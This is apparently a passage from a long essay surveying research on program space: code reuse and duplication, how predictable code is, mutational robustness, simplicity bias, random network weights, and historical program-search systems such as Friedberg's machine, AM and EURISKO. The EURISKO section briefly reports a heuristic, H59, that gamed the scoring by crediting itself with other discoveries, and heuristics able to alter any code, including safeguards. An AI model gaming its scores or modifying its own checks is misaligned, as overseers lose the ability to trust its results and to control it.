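He concludes that a domain with a high H will allow little reuse, whatever tools programmers have. This follows if the domain stays fixed, but a good library can change what people choose to write. For example, more people will write programs that draw maps once a convenient library for drawing them exists.

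Knowing that H is low also isn't enough to find the right library. Veldhuizen proves that some library reaches the limit, but the one in his proof contains every possible program, with the most likely ones first, which he calls "wildly impractical". He also proves that if H is between 0 and 1 and the domain's programs aren't needlessly long, no finite library can reach the limit, and neither can any infinite library generated by a fixed program. From this he infers that nobody can fully automate the discovery of useful components. That goes too far, because the theorem only covers reaching the limit exactly, with a program that receives no further input. An automated system could keep studying new software, as human library writers do.

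### Library calls on three Unix systems

Veldhuizen sees no way to calculate H from first principles except in toy cases. He instead tested the prediction that if programmers keep moving common patterns into libraries, programs should use the nth most popular routine roughly 1/n as often as the most popular one.

He counted references to library routines on machines running Linux, SunOS and Mac OS X. The Linux machine had 12,136 compiled files and 455,716 components, including the processor's own instructions. The counts on all three machines roughly followed the 1/n curve. If the Linux counts followed it exactly, the 100 most used components would account for 38% of all references.

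English word frequencies and many other things follow a similar curve, so this is only weak support for Veldhuizen's model. It also gives no value for H.

Another of his measurements is more relevant to Chollet's hypothesis that a small stock of patterns recurs everywhere. The number of different components in the code grew roughly as the amount of code to the power of 0.8, so twice as much code contained about 74% more of them. The number showed no sign of levelling off. But these components are whole routines, which could still be combinations of a much smaller number of ideas.

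### Which pieces of code are new

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010), Gabel and Su asked how much of a software project could be written only by copying and pasting pieces of existing code. They collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, totaling 420 million lines, and split the code into tokens (names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks). For each project, they measured the share of tokens that were part of a fragment of a given length that also appeared in another project.

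They did this once for exact matches and once after consistently replacing the names programmers had chosen, so that two fragments matched if they differed only in those names. The table gives the range of the medians across the three languages.

| Length of fragment | Exact matches | Matches after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3–10% | 48–72% |
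| 35 tokens | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 0–2% | 2–5% |
| 120 tokens | 0–1% | 1–3% |

If you ignore names, almost every line of code already exists somewhere else, but hardly any passage of a dozen lines does. Gabel and Su excluded identical files, files with the same name and the standard lines at the start of a file, so most matches are probably coincidences rather than copies. A larger collection probably wouldn't change the results much. For one strategy game, they repeated the test with larger and larger parts of the collection, and the number of matches had nearly stopped growing before they reached half of it.

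Some short fragments match because the grammar of a language allows few alternatives. But the study compared only text, so it counted two routines that do the same job in different ways as different. It may therefore underestimate how much programs have in common.

Gabel and Su suggest that a search by mutation and selection could use these results by rewarding candidates that look like ordinary software. Such a search could take nearly all its lines from existing code but would still have to find an arrangement that works.

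### Copies of whole files

Programmers also copy entire files. Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, examined 4.5 million projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Only 85 million of the projects' 428 million files were distinct, so about 80% were copies. Copies made up 94% of JavaScript files and 40% of Java files.

Much of this duplication is uninteresting. According to a summary of *DéjàVu* (2017), the biggest cause was that some JavaScript projects stored the libraries they used alongside their own code. Only 6% of projects did this, but they accounted for almost 70% of the files. The researchers also looked at 20 pairs of near-duplicates and found that a tool had generated most of them.

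*Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a later study of nearly 108 million open-source projects, found about 16 billion distinct file versions and 24 billion copies of them. If you count every appearance of a file in a project, about 60% are copies. Some 80% of the projects contained at least one copy. Only 6.9% of the distinct versions had ever spread to another project, but this doesn't contradict the figures above, because it counts each version once, however many copies there are.

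This copying shows that the same code is useful in many places, as Häggström would expect. But it is weak evidence of how much a truly new program would resemble old ones, because the people who copied these files already knew that they wanted them.

### How predictable code is

Hindle, Barr and colleagues measured how well a simple statistical model could predict the next token in a program in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012). The model bases its predictions on how often each token followed the last few tokens in other code. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for instance, it predicts `;i++){`. They scored it by the average number of bits of surprise per token. One bit means a choice between two equally likely tokens, two bits a choice among four, and eight bits a choice among 256.

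The best models scored just under eight bits on English books and articles. Scores on ten Java projects were much lower, some below two. If every distinct token in a project had been equally likely, the score would have been between 13 and 17.

Going from 15 bits per token to two would cut the possibilities for a 20-token fragment from 2^300 to effectively 2^40, which a computer could go through in 18 minutes at a billion a second. But a 10,000-token program would still have 2^20,000 possibilities at two bits per token, and the search would reach typical code first, which doesn't help if the program you need is unusual.

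Java has a much stricter grammar than English, so Hindle and colleagues checked whether grammar alone explained the difference. They trained the model on one Java project and tested it on another. It always did worse than when the training and test code came from the same project, so it must have learned patterns specific to individual projects as well as the rules of Java.

*Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings that punctuation and keywords make code seem more predictable than it is, and that most of the surprise comes from the names of variables and functions. But *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that removing such grammatical markers from both Java and English widened the gap in predictability between them, from three or four bits to between four and eight. The two findings are compatible because removing very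 predictable words such as "of" and "the" makes English harder to guess too.

Copied files are another source of error, because a model can score well just by memorizing files that appear in both the training and test data. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) calls this a "looming crisis" for research that applies machine learning to code.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison using neural networks in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 117 language models on code that others had already cleared of duplicates, and tested them on code outside the training set. Across a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data, the models predicted code better than similar models predicted ordinary language.

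They also needed far more data. With a fixed computing budget, a model did better with 150 tokens of code per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) than with 20, the usual recommendation for ordinary language. Luo and colleagues think this is because code is so repetitive that a model soon learns the common patterns and then needs much more data to learn anything new.

Nobody knows how predictable code could become with better models. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to their results. Under the one that fitted better, the error would eventually disappear as models grew, but under the other, most of the error in their best models would remain however large the models became.

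Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models on seven programming languages separately. They estimate that C# is the most predictable in the long run and Python the least, and attribute this partly to C#'s consistent naming conventions and the variety of styles in Python, which are habits of programmers. They also found patterns that carry over from one language to another. A model trained on equal amounts of Java and C# had 20% lower error on Java than a model trained on the same Java code twice. Mixing also helped most of the other languages, though Python usually did slightly worse.

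### What happens when you change a program at random

Repetition helps a designer who wants to reuse code, but a score-guided search needs working programs to have a reasonable chance of still working after small changes.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013), in *Software mutational robustness*, mutated 22 programs, from short sorting routines to widely used tools. Each mutation deleted, copied or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. They changed only code that the program's tests ran, and then ran the tests again. On average, 36.8% of the mutated programs still passed every test. The lowest figure for any of the 22 was 21.2%.

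For these programs, the result refutes the strongest form of the sceptical view, that variants of a working program are no more promising than any other program.

Weak tests, which can miss the damage a mutation does, seem to explain some of the robustness that Schulte and colleagues found, but not most of it. Four sorting programs had tests that covered every statement and every instruction, and 26.7% of their mutants passed. For a set of small programs with thousands of tests each, the figure was 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for larger programs with patchier tests. The researchers also read 35 surviving mutants of one sorting program and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did unnecessary work.

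A program can accumulate many of these harmless changes and still work. The researchers started from a sorting program of 175 instructions, made random changes one at a time, and kept only the versions that passed the tests. After 250 accepted changes, they still had a hundred working variants, even when they didn't allow the program to grow.

Harmless changes can also lead to improvements, as they did for Wolfram's automata. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the existing tests. They then ran a new test that exposed the bug. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed this test, although the researchers had generated the variants without targeting that bug.

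But fixing a small planted bug is very different from adding a new ability. The mutations only rearranged statements that a programmer had already written, so the resulting programs stayed in a very favourable part of program space. The tests show whether a single change does harm, but not how many simultaneous changes an improvement would require. Programs with the same robustness could have small or large coupling widths, and in Silva's model the coupling width determines how much computation a search takes.

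This is a gap in the evidence on modularity generally, which doesn't show how far someone could *improve* one part of a program while leaving the rest alone. Library calls show only that programmers divide software into parts, as Simon would expect, and the mutation results show only that many statements can change without requiring changes to others.

### Code written by language models

Language models can also propose candidates for a program search. They learned to write code largely from human examples, so you would expect their code to be repetitive too. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) cites a measure of repeated four-token sequences that was 1.7 for generated code and 0.28 for human prose. Because the comparison is with prose, it doesn't show that generated code is more repetitive than code written by programmers. The paper suggests that the repetition comes from copied code in the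 models' training data.

The models may also make different people's programs more alike. *From Bias To Improved Prompts* (2025) states that users with similar requests get similar code, and that this code then spreads.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used a detector to find code in real projects that a language model had probably written, then compared it with GPTCloneBench, a collection of generated code. Two of the projects had no matches. In three others, the share of code with a match was mostly below 1% and never above 3.09%.

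The low rate is less surprising given that the study compared whole files and whole routines, since Gabel and Su had found that long passages of human code are also nearly always unique. The detector can also be wrong, and a benchmark holds only a tiny sample of what language models have written. Repeating Gabel and Su's study with generated code would be a better test, but it still wouldn't provide independent evidence about program space, because the models learned from code written by the same programmers.

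### Programmers, tasks or program space

All these studies examine programs that people wrote and decided to keep, so the regularities they found might come from the programmers rather than from the space of possible programs. Hindle and colleagues expected code to be predictable because it is "created by humans at work", with limited time and attention. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) supports this explanation. Java remained more repetitive than ordinary English after the researchers had allowed for grammar, but legal English, technical English and English written as a second language were repetitive in much the same way as code. People seem to fall back on familiar phrases when writing is difficult.

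Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, likewise attributes the robustness of software to the evolutionary forces that shaped it. Programmers constantly edit their code, and fragile programs may not last. But this can't fully explain robustness, since Wolfram's evolved automata also tolerated many changes, and no programmer had written them.

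Other regularities probably come from the tasks. Programs in any language have to go through lists, compare values and deal with missing data, which may be why training on C# helps a model predict Java. Regularities of this kind would be useful to any searcher with similar tasks, human or not. The measurements don't separate them from regularities that come from programmers' habits.

An optimist can reply that a searcher needs regularity only among *useful* programs. Veldhuizen's model makes this precise by giving almost no probability to programs that nobody wants. In the example with H = 0.3, the wanted programs make up about 2^−700,000 of all strings of their length. Nearly all the other strings are random, but that doesn't affect how much a library can save.

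The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that what holds for useful programs also holds for intelligent ones. Nobody has measured H for intelligence, which would require a varied sample of intelligent programs that someone could read and compare.

Even a measured value of H might not show how hard it is to find an intelligent program. If only one program were intelligent, H would be zero, because a library containing that program would supply all the code, but the program would be no easier to find. A searcher needs to know how much of an intelligent program they would still have to find if they already had all existing software. Shen's conditional complexity measures this, but putting an upper limit on it by building the intelligent program from existing parts requires already having the program.

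## What programs chosen at random tend to do

Drawing programs at random removes the influence of programmers' habits. In many of the systems that researchers have tried, the outputs of these programs are much simpler than a series of coin tosses, and often too simple to be useful. If random program text always produced random behaviour, you could learn nothing about the rest of the programs by testing some of them.

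### A monkey types pi

Suppose a monkey hits keys at random on a keyboard with 100 keys. The chance that its first 15,000 keystrokes are the first 15,000 digits of pi is 1 in 100^15,000, or 1 in 10^30,000. Now suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a C program. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018), a C program of only 133 characters can print those digits. The chance of typing that program is 1 in 100^133, or 1 in 10^266, so running the keystrokes as a program makes the digits about 10^29,734 times more likely to appear.

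They are still not going to appear. At a billion attempts a second, you would expect to wait more than 10^249 years.

The physicist Ard Louis notes in *'Simplicity bias' in science* that the computer makes hardly any difference for most strings, because few can be compressed much. The digits of pi are an exception because they have a very short description. They still look random to someone who doesn't recognise them, and an ordinary file compressor compresses them no better than random digits.

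### The coding theorem

The monkey's advantage is a case of a general theorem. Take Hutter's machine, which runs programs drawn by coin flips. Let P(x) be the probability that it outputs the string x, and K(x) the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The coding theorem, which Levin proved in the 1970s, states that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c depends on the machine but not on x.

The lower bound is easy to prove. Coin flips produce the shortest program for x with probability 2^(−K(x)), and any other programs that print x can only add to that. The upper bound is more surprising. Levin proved that all the other programs together can raise the probability of x by at most the fixed factor 2^c, so a string that many long programs print can't be likely unless it also has a short program.

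A string with a 30-bit shortest program is therefore about 2^70, or 10^21, times as likely as one with a 100-bit shortest program, to within that factor. Nobody knows how large the factor is in most practical cases, and the choice of language can make it enormous. You could design a general-purpose language in which the letter H on its own is a program that prints *Hamlet*. About one in a hundred random programs typed on the monkey's keyboard would then print the play. The theorem still holds, since *Hamlet* has a one-letter program in this language, but you need to know the language to predict which strings will be common.

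### Systems that are not general-purpose computers

The theorem applies to machines that can run any program, and most systems in nature can't. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for any fixed rule that maps a finite set of inputs to outputs.

Their argument uses a program that contains the rule, applies it to every input and counts how often each output comes up. The program then assigns each output a code word, with shorter words for more common outputs, as in Morse code. An output that comes from 1 in 1,024 inputs gets a code word of about 11 bits. Anyone who has the rule can recover the output from its code word, so the output has a description of about 11 bits plus a fixed amount for the decoding. If the rule is also short, the output has a short description even for someone who starts without the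 rule.

This gives an upper limit on the probability of each output:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x from a file-compression method, and a and b are constants that differ from rule to rule. Dingle and colleagues call the resulting tendency simplicity bias. They expect it when the rule is simple and nonlinear, has many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and doesn't produce many strings like the digits of pi, whose complexity the compressor would overestimate.

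They tested the formula by feeding random inputs into several scientific models. One takes a chain of 55 RNA letters and predicts which letters pair up when the molecule folds. Another simulates a cell's daily rhythm. This model has 15 parameters, each with eight possible values, and its output records whether the concentration of one substance is rising or falling at each of 50 moments.

| Rule | Share of outputs that half of all inputs lead to | Slope a |
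|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA | under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Daily rhythm of a cell | 2% | 0.31 |
| Financial trading | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Plant growth | 3% | 0.13 |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | under 0.1% | no simplicity bias |

In the first four rows, the common outputs are simple. The matrix in the last row has 1,024 entries, each randomly set to 1 or −1. It also produces a few outputs much more often than the rest, but these are no simpler than the others, because they depend on the arbitrary details of the matrix. Dingle and colleagues then built whole matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row of entries one place. Simplicity bias appeared only when that row was very simple.

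The constants strongly affect how fast the limit falls as complexity rises. Ten extra bits of measured complexity lower the limit by a factor of 64 in the trading model but only about 2.5 in the plant model. Louis has written, in *Professor Ard Louis on symmetry in evolution*, that each bit saved in describing an RNA shape doubles its frequency in nature. At the slope fitted for chains of 55 letters, a doubling would take about three bits.

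The formula also gives only an upper limit, so simple outputs can be rare, and a rule that makes all outputs equally likely doesn't violate it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that the formula doesn't imply that a rule has any bias, only that any bias will favour simple outputs. By October 2025, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers had observed simplicity bias in systems including protein structures, simple automata and neural networks. But *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that nobody has yet determined in general which systems will show it.

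### Tiles that assemble themselves

Mutations change genomes at random, and development turns a genome into a body, so it is also a rule that maps inputs to outputs. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) asked whether development favours simple bodies.

One study used a model in which square tiles stick together. The genome is a string of 384 bits that labels the four edges of 16 kinds of tile. Some labels match, so an edge labelled 1 sticks to one labelled 2, and 3 sticks to 4. The computer puts down one tile and keeps adding others where their edges match, until nothing more fits.

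There are 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles. Johnston and colleagues simulated evolution with a score that was equally high for all of these shapes and lower for any other size. The 17 most symmetric shapes make up only about one in a million of the possibilities, but about 30% of the runs ended with one of them, roughly 230,000 times as often as if every shape were equally likely.

Selection can't explain this preference, because all the 16-tile shapes had the same score. Symmetric shapes were more common because they use the same kinds of tile in several places and so depend on fewer edge labels. The rest of the genome can vary freely, so many more genomes produce each symmetric shape. When the researchers drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection, the 16-tile shapes appeared in about the same proportions as in the evolutionary runs.

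They found similar patterns in biological data. They analysed 34,287 protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules that stick together much as the tiles do. Complexes of six molecules were far more symmetric than arrangements picked at random from all the possible ones. RNA chains of 30 letters can fold in about three million ways, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. Folds that came up more often in random sequences also tended to occur more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. They also tried five million random settings of 156 parameters in a model of cell division in yeast. The behaviour of real yeast was both the simplest and the most common they found.

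Selection may still have contributed to the simplicity of real proteins. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that many problems in nature come from simple physical laws, and that the best solutions to such problems tend to be simple too. This can't explain the simplicity seen in the tile simulation, where every shape of the right size gets the same score, but the protein data can't rule it out for proteins.

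Johnston and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias might also lead to modularity. Since many genomes produce each simple shape, mutations are less likely to change it. A protein that tolerates mutations can acquire a new sticky patch without losing its old function, which makes it easier to combine into something larger. Evolution would then get something like Simon's stable units without selecting for them. The argument is plausible, but the simulations measured symmetry and complexity, and didn't test whether modules form. The researchers also expect little bias in traits that depend on many genes.

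A later study found simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", computer drawings that grow from a few numerical genes. But *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) says the bias will be much harder to test for in the growth of real bodies, because there is far less data than for RNA or proteins.

### What happens as programs get longer

The computer scientists William Langdon and Riccardo Poli studied random computer programs. In the simplest case, a program is a list of instructions that run from top to bottom and change the contents of a small memory. Beyond a certain length, the share of programs that compute a particular function hardly changes, so useful programs don't become any scarcer as programs get longer.

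But according to *How many Good Programs are there?* (2002), most long random programs of this kind compute constants, meaning they give the same output whatever the input, and most of the others compute simple functions. This happens because instructions overwrite the memory. Once two different inputs lead to the same memory contents, every later instruction has the same effect on both. Each overwriting instruction is another chance for this to happen, so eventually the output no longer depends on the input.

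Random programs may have to be very long before most of them return the same output for every input. *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* estimates that 90% of programs do so at a length of 1.6 × n × 2^N instructions, where n is the size of the input and N the size of the memory, both in bits. With an 8-bit input, that is about 3,300 instructions for 8 bits of memory and about 55 billion for 32 bits. This limiting behavior therefore describes tiny computers well, but not the programs people will write for real ones.

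The outcome is different if the instructions can't destroy information. *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* (Langdon, 2018) analyses programs whose every step can be undone, so two different inputs can never lead to the same memory contents. If the score is the number of correct output bits, long random programs do about as well as tossing a coin for each bit. One of Langdon's test problems has six input bits and one output bit, so a program has to get 64 answers right. The chance that a long random program does so is roughly 1 in 2^64, or 1 in 10^19.

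Whether random programs behave randomly depends on the language, and it doesn't determine whether a search will work. Langdon found that the test problem suited an evolutionary search, even though random programs for it did no better than coin tosses.

### Networks with random weights

A neural network's weights determine what it computes, so they act as its program. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argues that random weights should mostly produce simple functions, because the rule that turns weights into a function is itself simple, and reports experiments in which they did.

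Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strong this bias has to be for a network to learn. Their networks output yes or no for each of the 128 possible combinations of seven bits, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights for a ten-layer network and estimated the complexity K of each function that came up.

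When a network's weights were drawn at random with a moderate spread, the probability that it computed a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel. A random network was therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

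A slightly weaker bias would make complex functions come up more often than simple ones. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.1K), and functions with 100 more bits of complexity would come up about 1,000 times as often. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in their network by making the spread of the weights eight times wider. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but nearly all the functions that came up were complex.

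They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. 2^64 functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked from these at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with the stronger bias did much better than the other when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A wider spread of weights also made networks worse at classifying new images in tests with handwritten digits and small photographs.

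Simplicity bias therefore helps only to the extent that the functions people want to learn are simple. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress of systems such as GPT-4 comes from additional biases that the training method introduces.

### Guessing weights until they fit

If random networks favour simple functions, you should be able to learn by pure guessing. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), repeatedly drawing all of a network's weights at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly.

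*Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the work, describes a network that had more than 10,000 weights and was given between 2 and 32 training images of two kinds. Some settings of its weights classify every training image correctly and get all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks that Chiang and colleagues found by guessing did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

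*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the design of the network. The result holds with a different measure of error, but not with a network designed without a bias towards simple functions. Both designs have settings that fit the training images and fail on new ones, but drawing settings at random is unlikely to find them in an ordinary network.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks found by guessing with networks trained by gradient descent only when their loss was similar. Loss is a measure of error that also accounts for the network's confidence. Most of the networks they found by guessing had a relatively high loss, and they acknowledge that gradient descent would have done much better if they had not matched the networks by loss. In another set of experiments, networks that fitted the training data by chance did badly on new data.

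Later work suggests that gradient training's advantage over random guessing depends on the amount of data and the shape of the network. In networks whose weights can take only two values, that advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. A proof for matrix factorization, a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, shows that guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider and can do worse than gradient descent. The proof also shows that guessing generalises better as the network gets deeper. Chiang and colleagues had found that wider networks did better, so results from one kind of network may not carry over to another.

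Guessing also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Labeling 32 images of two kinds by coin toss gets them all right once in about four billion attempts. For the 60,000 training images in the standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten possible labels, random labels are all correct once in 10^60,000 attempts. Simplicity bias improves these odds, but not enough to make guessing practical. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to methods that make small changes to the best network so far. These did about as well as gradient descent, but the researchers don't count this as direct evidence about random drawing because the methods use scores to guide the search.

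### How much this helps a search

Researchers can also try to exploit simplicity bias. Hector Zenil's team evolved artificial gene networks towards chosen targets, and the networks reached them significantly faster when mutations favoured simple results. Lee Spector, who evolves computer programs, told Quanta Magazine that rewarding short programs can backfire, because it removes apparently useless code that later generations might have needed. His team shortened programs only after evolution had finished, sometimes to a quarter of their length, and the shorter versions worked better on new data.

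Simple solutions can also be misleading. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple solution probably relies on a shortcut. For instance, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A searcher who prefers simple programs will tend to find the shortcut first.

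Randomly chosen programs tend to produce simple outputs, but this makes a random search feasible only when the target is very simple. By the coding theorem, it takes about 2^K attempts to produce an output whose shortest program has K bits. Such a search could find an intelligent program if about 60 bits were enough to describe it, but nobody knows of one that short.

The estimates for trained networks are far less encouraging. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that networks that had only memorised their training data occupy a smaller part of the space of weights than networks that do well on new data, as you would expect if random weights favour simple functions. They also estimated the chance that weights drawn from the distribution used to initialise Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would produce nearly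 the same predictions as the trained model. The chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is like calling 1.2 billion coin tosses correctly in a row. This is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, more than Turing's figure of a billion bits for a machine that could pass for human, although Pythia 31M is far less capable than such a machine.

The method tends to underestimate these chances, and other networks might predict text just as well in different ways, so the chance of drawing any network as good as Pythia 31M is higher, though nobody knows by how much. Its makers found its weights with an ordinary run of gradient descent rather than by random draws.

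## Attempts to search program space directly, from 1958 to 2026

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to find useful programs by changing code and testing the result. In one of the earliest experiments, this did worse than picking programs at random.

### A machine that did worse than chance

In the summer of 1957, Friedberg used an IBM 704 computer to test whether a machine could learn to write its own programs. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he reasoned that if we want a machine to translate languages or run an organisation, we must either work out exact instructions or build a machine that can "do things without being told precisely how".

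The 704 simulated a much simpler computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman's programs had 64 instructions. A typical task was to look at two bits in memory and store a 1 in a particular place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. The learner chose an instruction for each of the 64 places, and the teacher checked whether the program worked. Each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same places again.

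Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the experiment in 1961. He reported that the machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

Part of the trouble was that the learner changed one instruction at a time. If most single changes don't affect what a program does, the learner keeps testing the same failure, whereas a new random program at least fails in a different way. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried various changes to the method and compared the results with machines that had no scoring mechanism. With these changes, and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine did only slightly worse than chance. They concluded that the scoring helped. Minsky disagreed because he thought each change had made the search more random, which would bring its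 results closer to chance whether or not the machine was learning.

Minsky thought the main problem was how the machine assigned credit. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if earlier instructions have computed the right result, so it makes little sense to reward it separately. He argued that only groups of instructions that work together, such as subroutines, can be credited with a success. In Silva's terms, the task had a large coupling width, and the score was only "right" or "wrong".

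The researchers had some success when they split a problem into parts and let the machine solve them in order, without rewarding individual instructions. As with Simon's example of a safe whose dials click when set correctly, the machine could find each part of the solution separately, but only because people had divided the problem and provided the feedback.

### AM and the fit between Lisp and mathematics

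The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started from programs that were already meaningful. His program AM, from the mid-1970s, looked for new mathematical concepts by altering old ones. It used many heuristics, or rules of thumb, to suggest what to try next and to judge how interesting the results were.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that AM stored each concept with a short Lisp program that checked whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" there, it got a program that recognised lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM would then look for examples of the new concept and for patterns in them.

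AM later discovered arithmetic, but Lenat attached little significance to this. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once, which is the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions.

AM eventually stopped finding much. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the problem seemed to be a lack of heuristics for the new fields AM had uncovered. The obvious remedy was to have AM explore heuristics too, so Lenat let the heuristics alter one another, but the results were repeatedly terrible.

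This failure led Lenat to a different explanation of AM's success, which he and Brown both defended. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so common mathematical concepts have very short definitions in it. A small change to a short definition often gives the definition of another useful concept. AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, which made its success look to Lenat "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to the longer definitions rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were even harder to alter usefully, because some had conditions or actions that filled more than a page.

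AM therefore depended on a real but local regularity of program space. Useful concepts were close together in Lisp as long as they were simple and mathematical.

### EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, needed a language in which small changes to heuristics would also make sense. Lenat broke each heuristic into many small pieces, called slots. For example, many heuristics finished by printing something, so he created a separate slot for final printing and removed the printing commands from the rest of the code. Over about six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three. A high percentage of small changes then produced valid heuristics.

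One of EURISKO's failures shows how it worked. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and EURISKO had another heuristic for trying to generalise any heuristic with such a record. H12 had a quick test for possible relevance, which required several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote a few new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It tried these out cautiously, recorded how they did, and permanently adopted the one about AND and OR and a variant of another.

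EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships with a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. Its fleet won the US national tournament in 1981. The 1982 rules removed most of the advantages of that fleet's unusual features, but EURISKO won again with a new fleet. Nobody connected with the project had played the game before the first tournament. The search started from 146 concepts entered by hand, such as kinds of weapon and damage, and took more than a thousand hours of computing time.

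EURISKO also designed three-dimensional electronic devices. About one in 500 of the plausible candidates it examined was interesting. Lenat remarked that at one in a billion, the task would have been unsuitable for automation in the 1980s, and at one in five, nobody would have needed an AI program.

Some heuristics exploited the scoring system. One, called H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat's team eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so the team had to protect a small part of the program from modification.

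EURISKO could have continued making discoveries only if its language had expanded to describe them. Every new subject needs slots that suit it, and EURISKO defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But it could redesign itself only to a limited extent. Lenat had hoped that it would improve its own control code, but every attempt produced bugs.

Two years later, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, concluded that machine learning and automatic programming had trouble "scaling up" because the programs lacked a large store of knowledge about the real world. They planned to spend the next decade building one, starting with a lot of manual work. They expected a system to learn more easily as it knew more, because it could take in a new fact by analogy with something similar it already knew.

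### Why code is hard to search

Many later researchers also tried to evolve code, but their methods sometimes did no better than random sampling. *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning* (Looks and Goertzel, 2008) attributes this to several properties of programs.

Programs have no fixed size or shape, so you can't treat them as points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, which many learning methods require.

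Another is that many different program texts do exactly the same thing. Suppose a program has to check that five conditions all hold, in a language where AND can join only two things at a time. The conditions can be ordered in 120 ways and the brackets placed in 14, which makes 1,680 ways to write the same test. A search that doesn't recognise these as equivalent may test the same behaviour repeatedly, as Friedberg's machine probably did.

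Small edits can also have large effects. Changing one "less than" to "greater than" can make a sorting program put names in reverse order. A search by small steps works only if programs with similar text usually behave similarly. In Schulte's mutation experiments, nearly two-thirds of the altered programs failed at least one test.

Finally, programs of the same length can differ enormously in how much time and memory they need. Some never finish, so the searcher has to decide when to stop running a program.

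Looks and Goertzel don't think switching to another general-purpose programming language would solve these problems. They propose using knowledge of how the language works to rewrite every program in a normal form, a standard way of writing it. In their system, AND can join any number of conditions, so a chain of ANDs needs no brackets. Simplification rules remove redundant code, such as the second x in "x and x and y". Other rules reduce repetition. In one example, defining a function for the shared part of three nearly identical expressions cuts the total from 19 symbols to 15.

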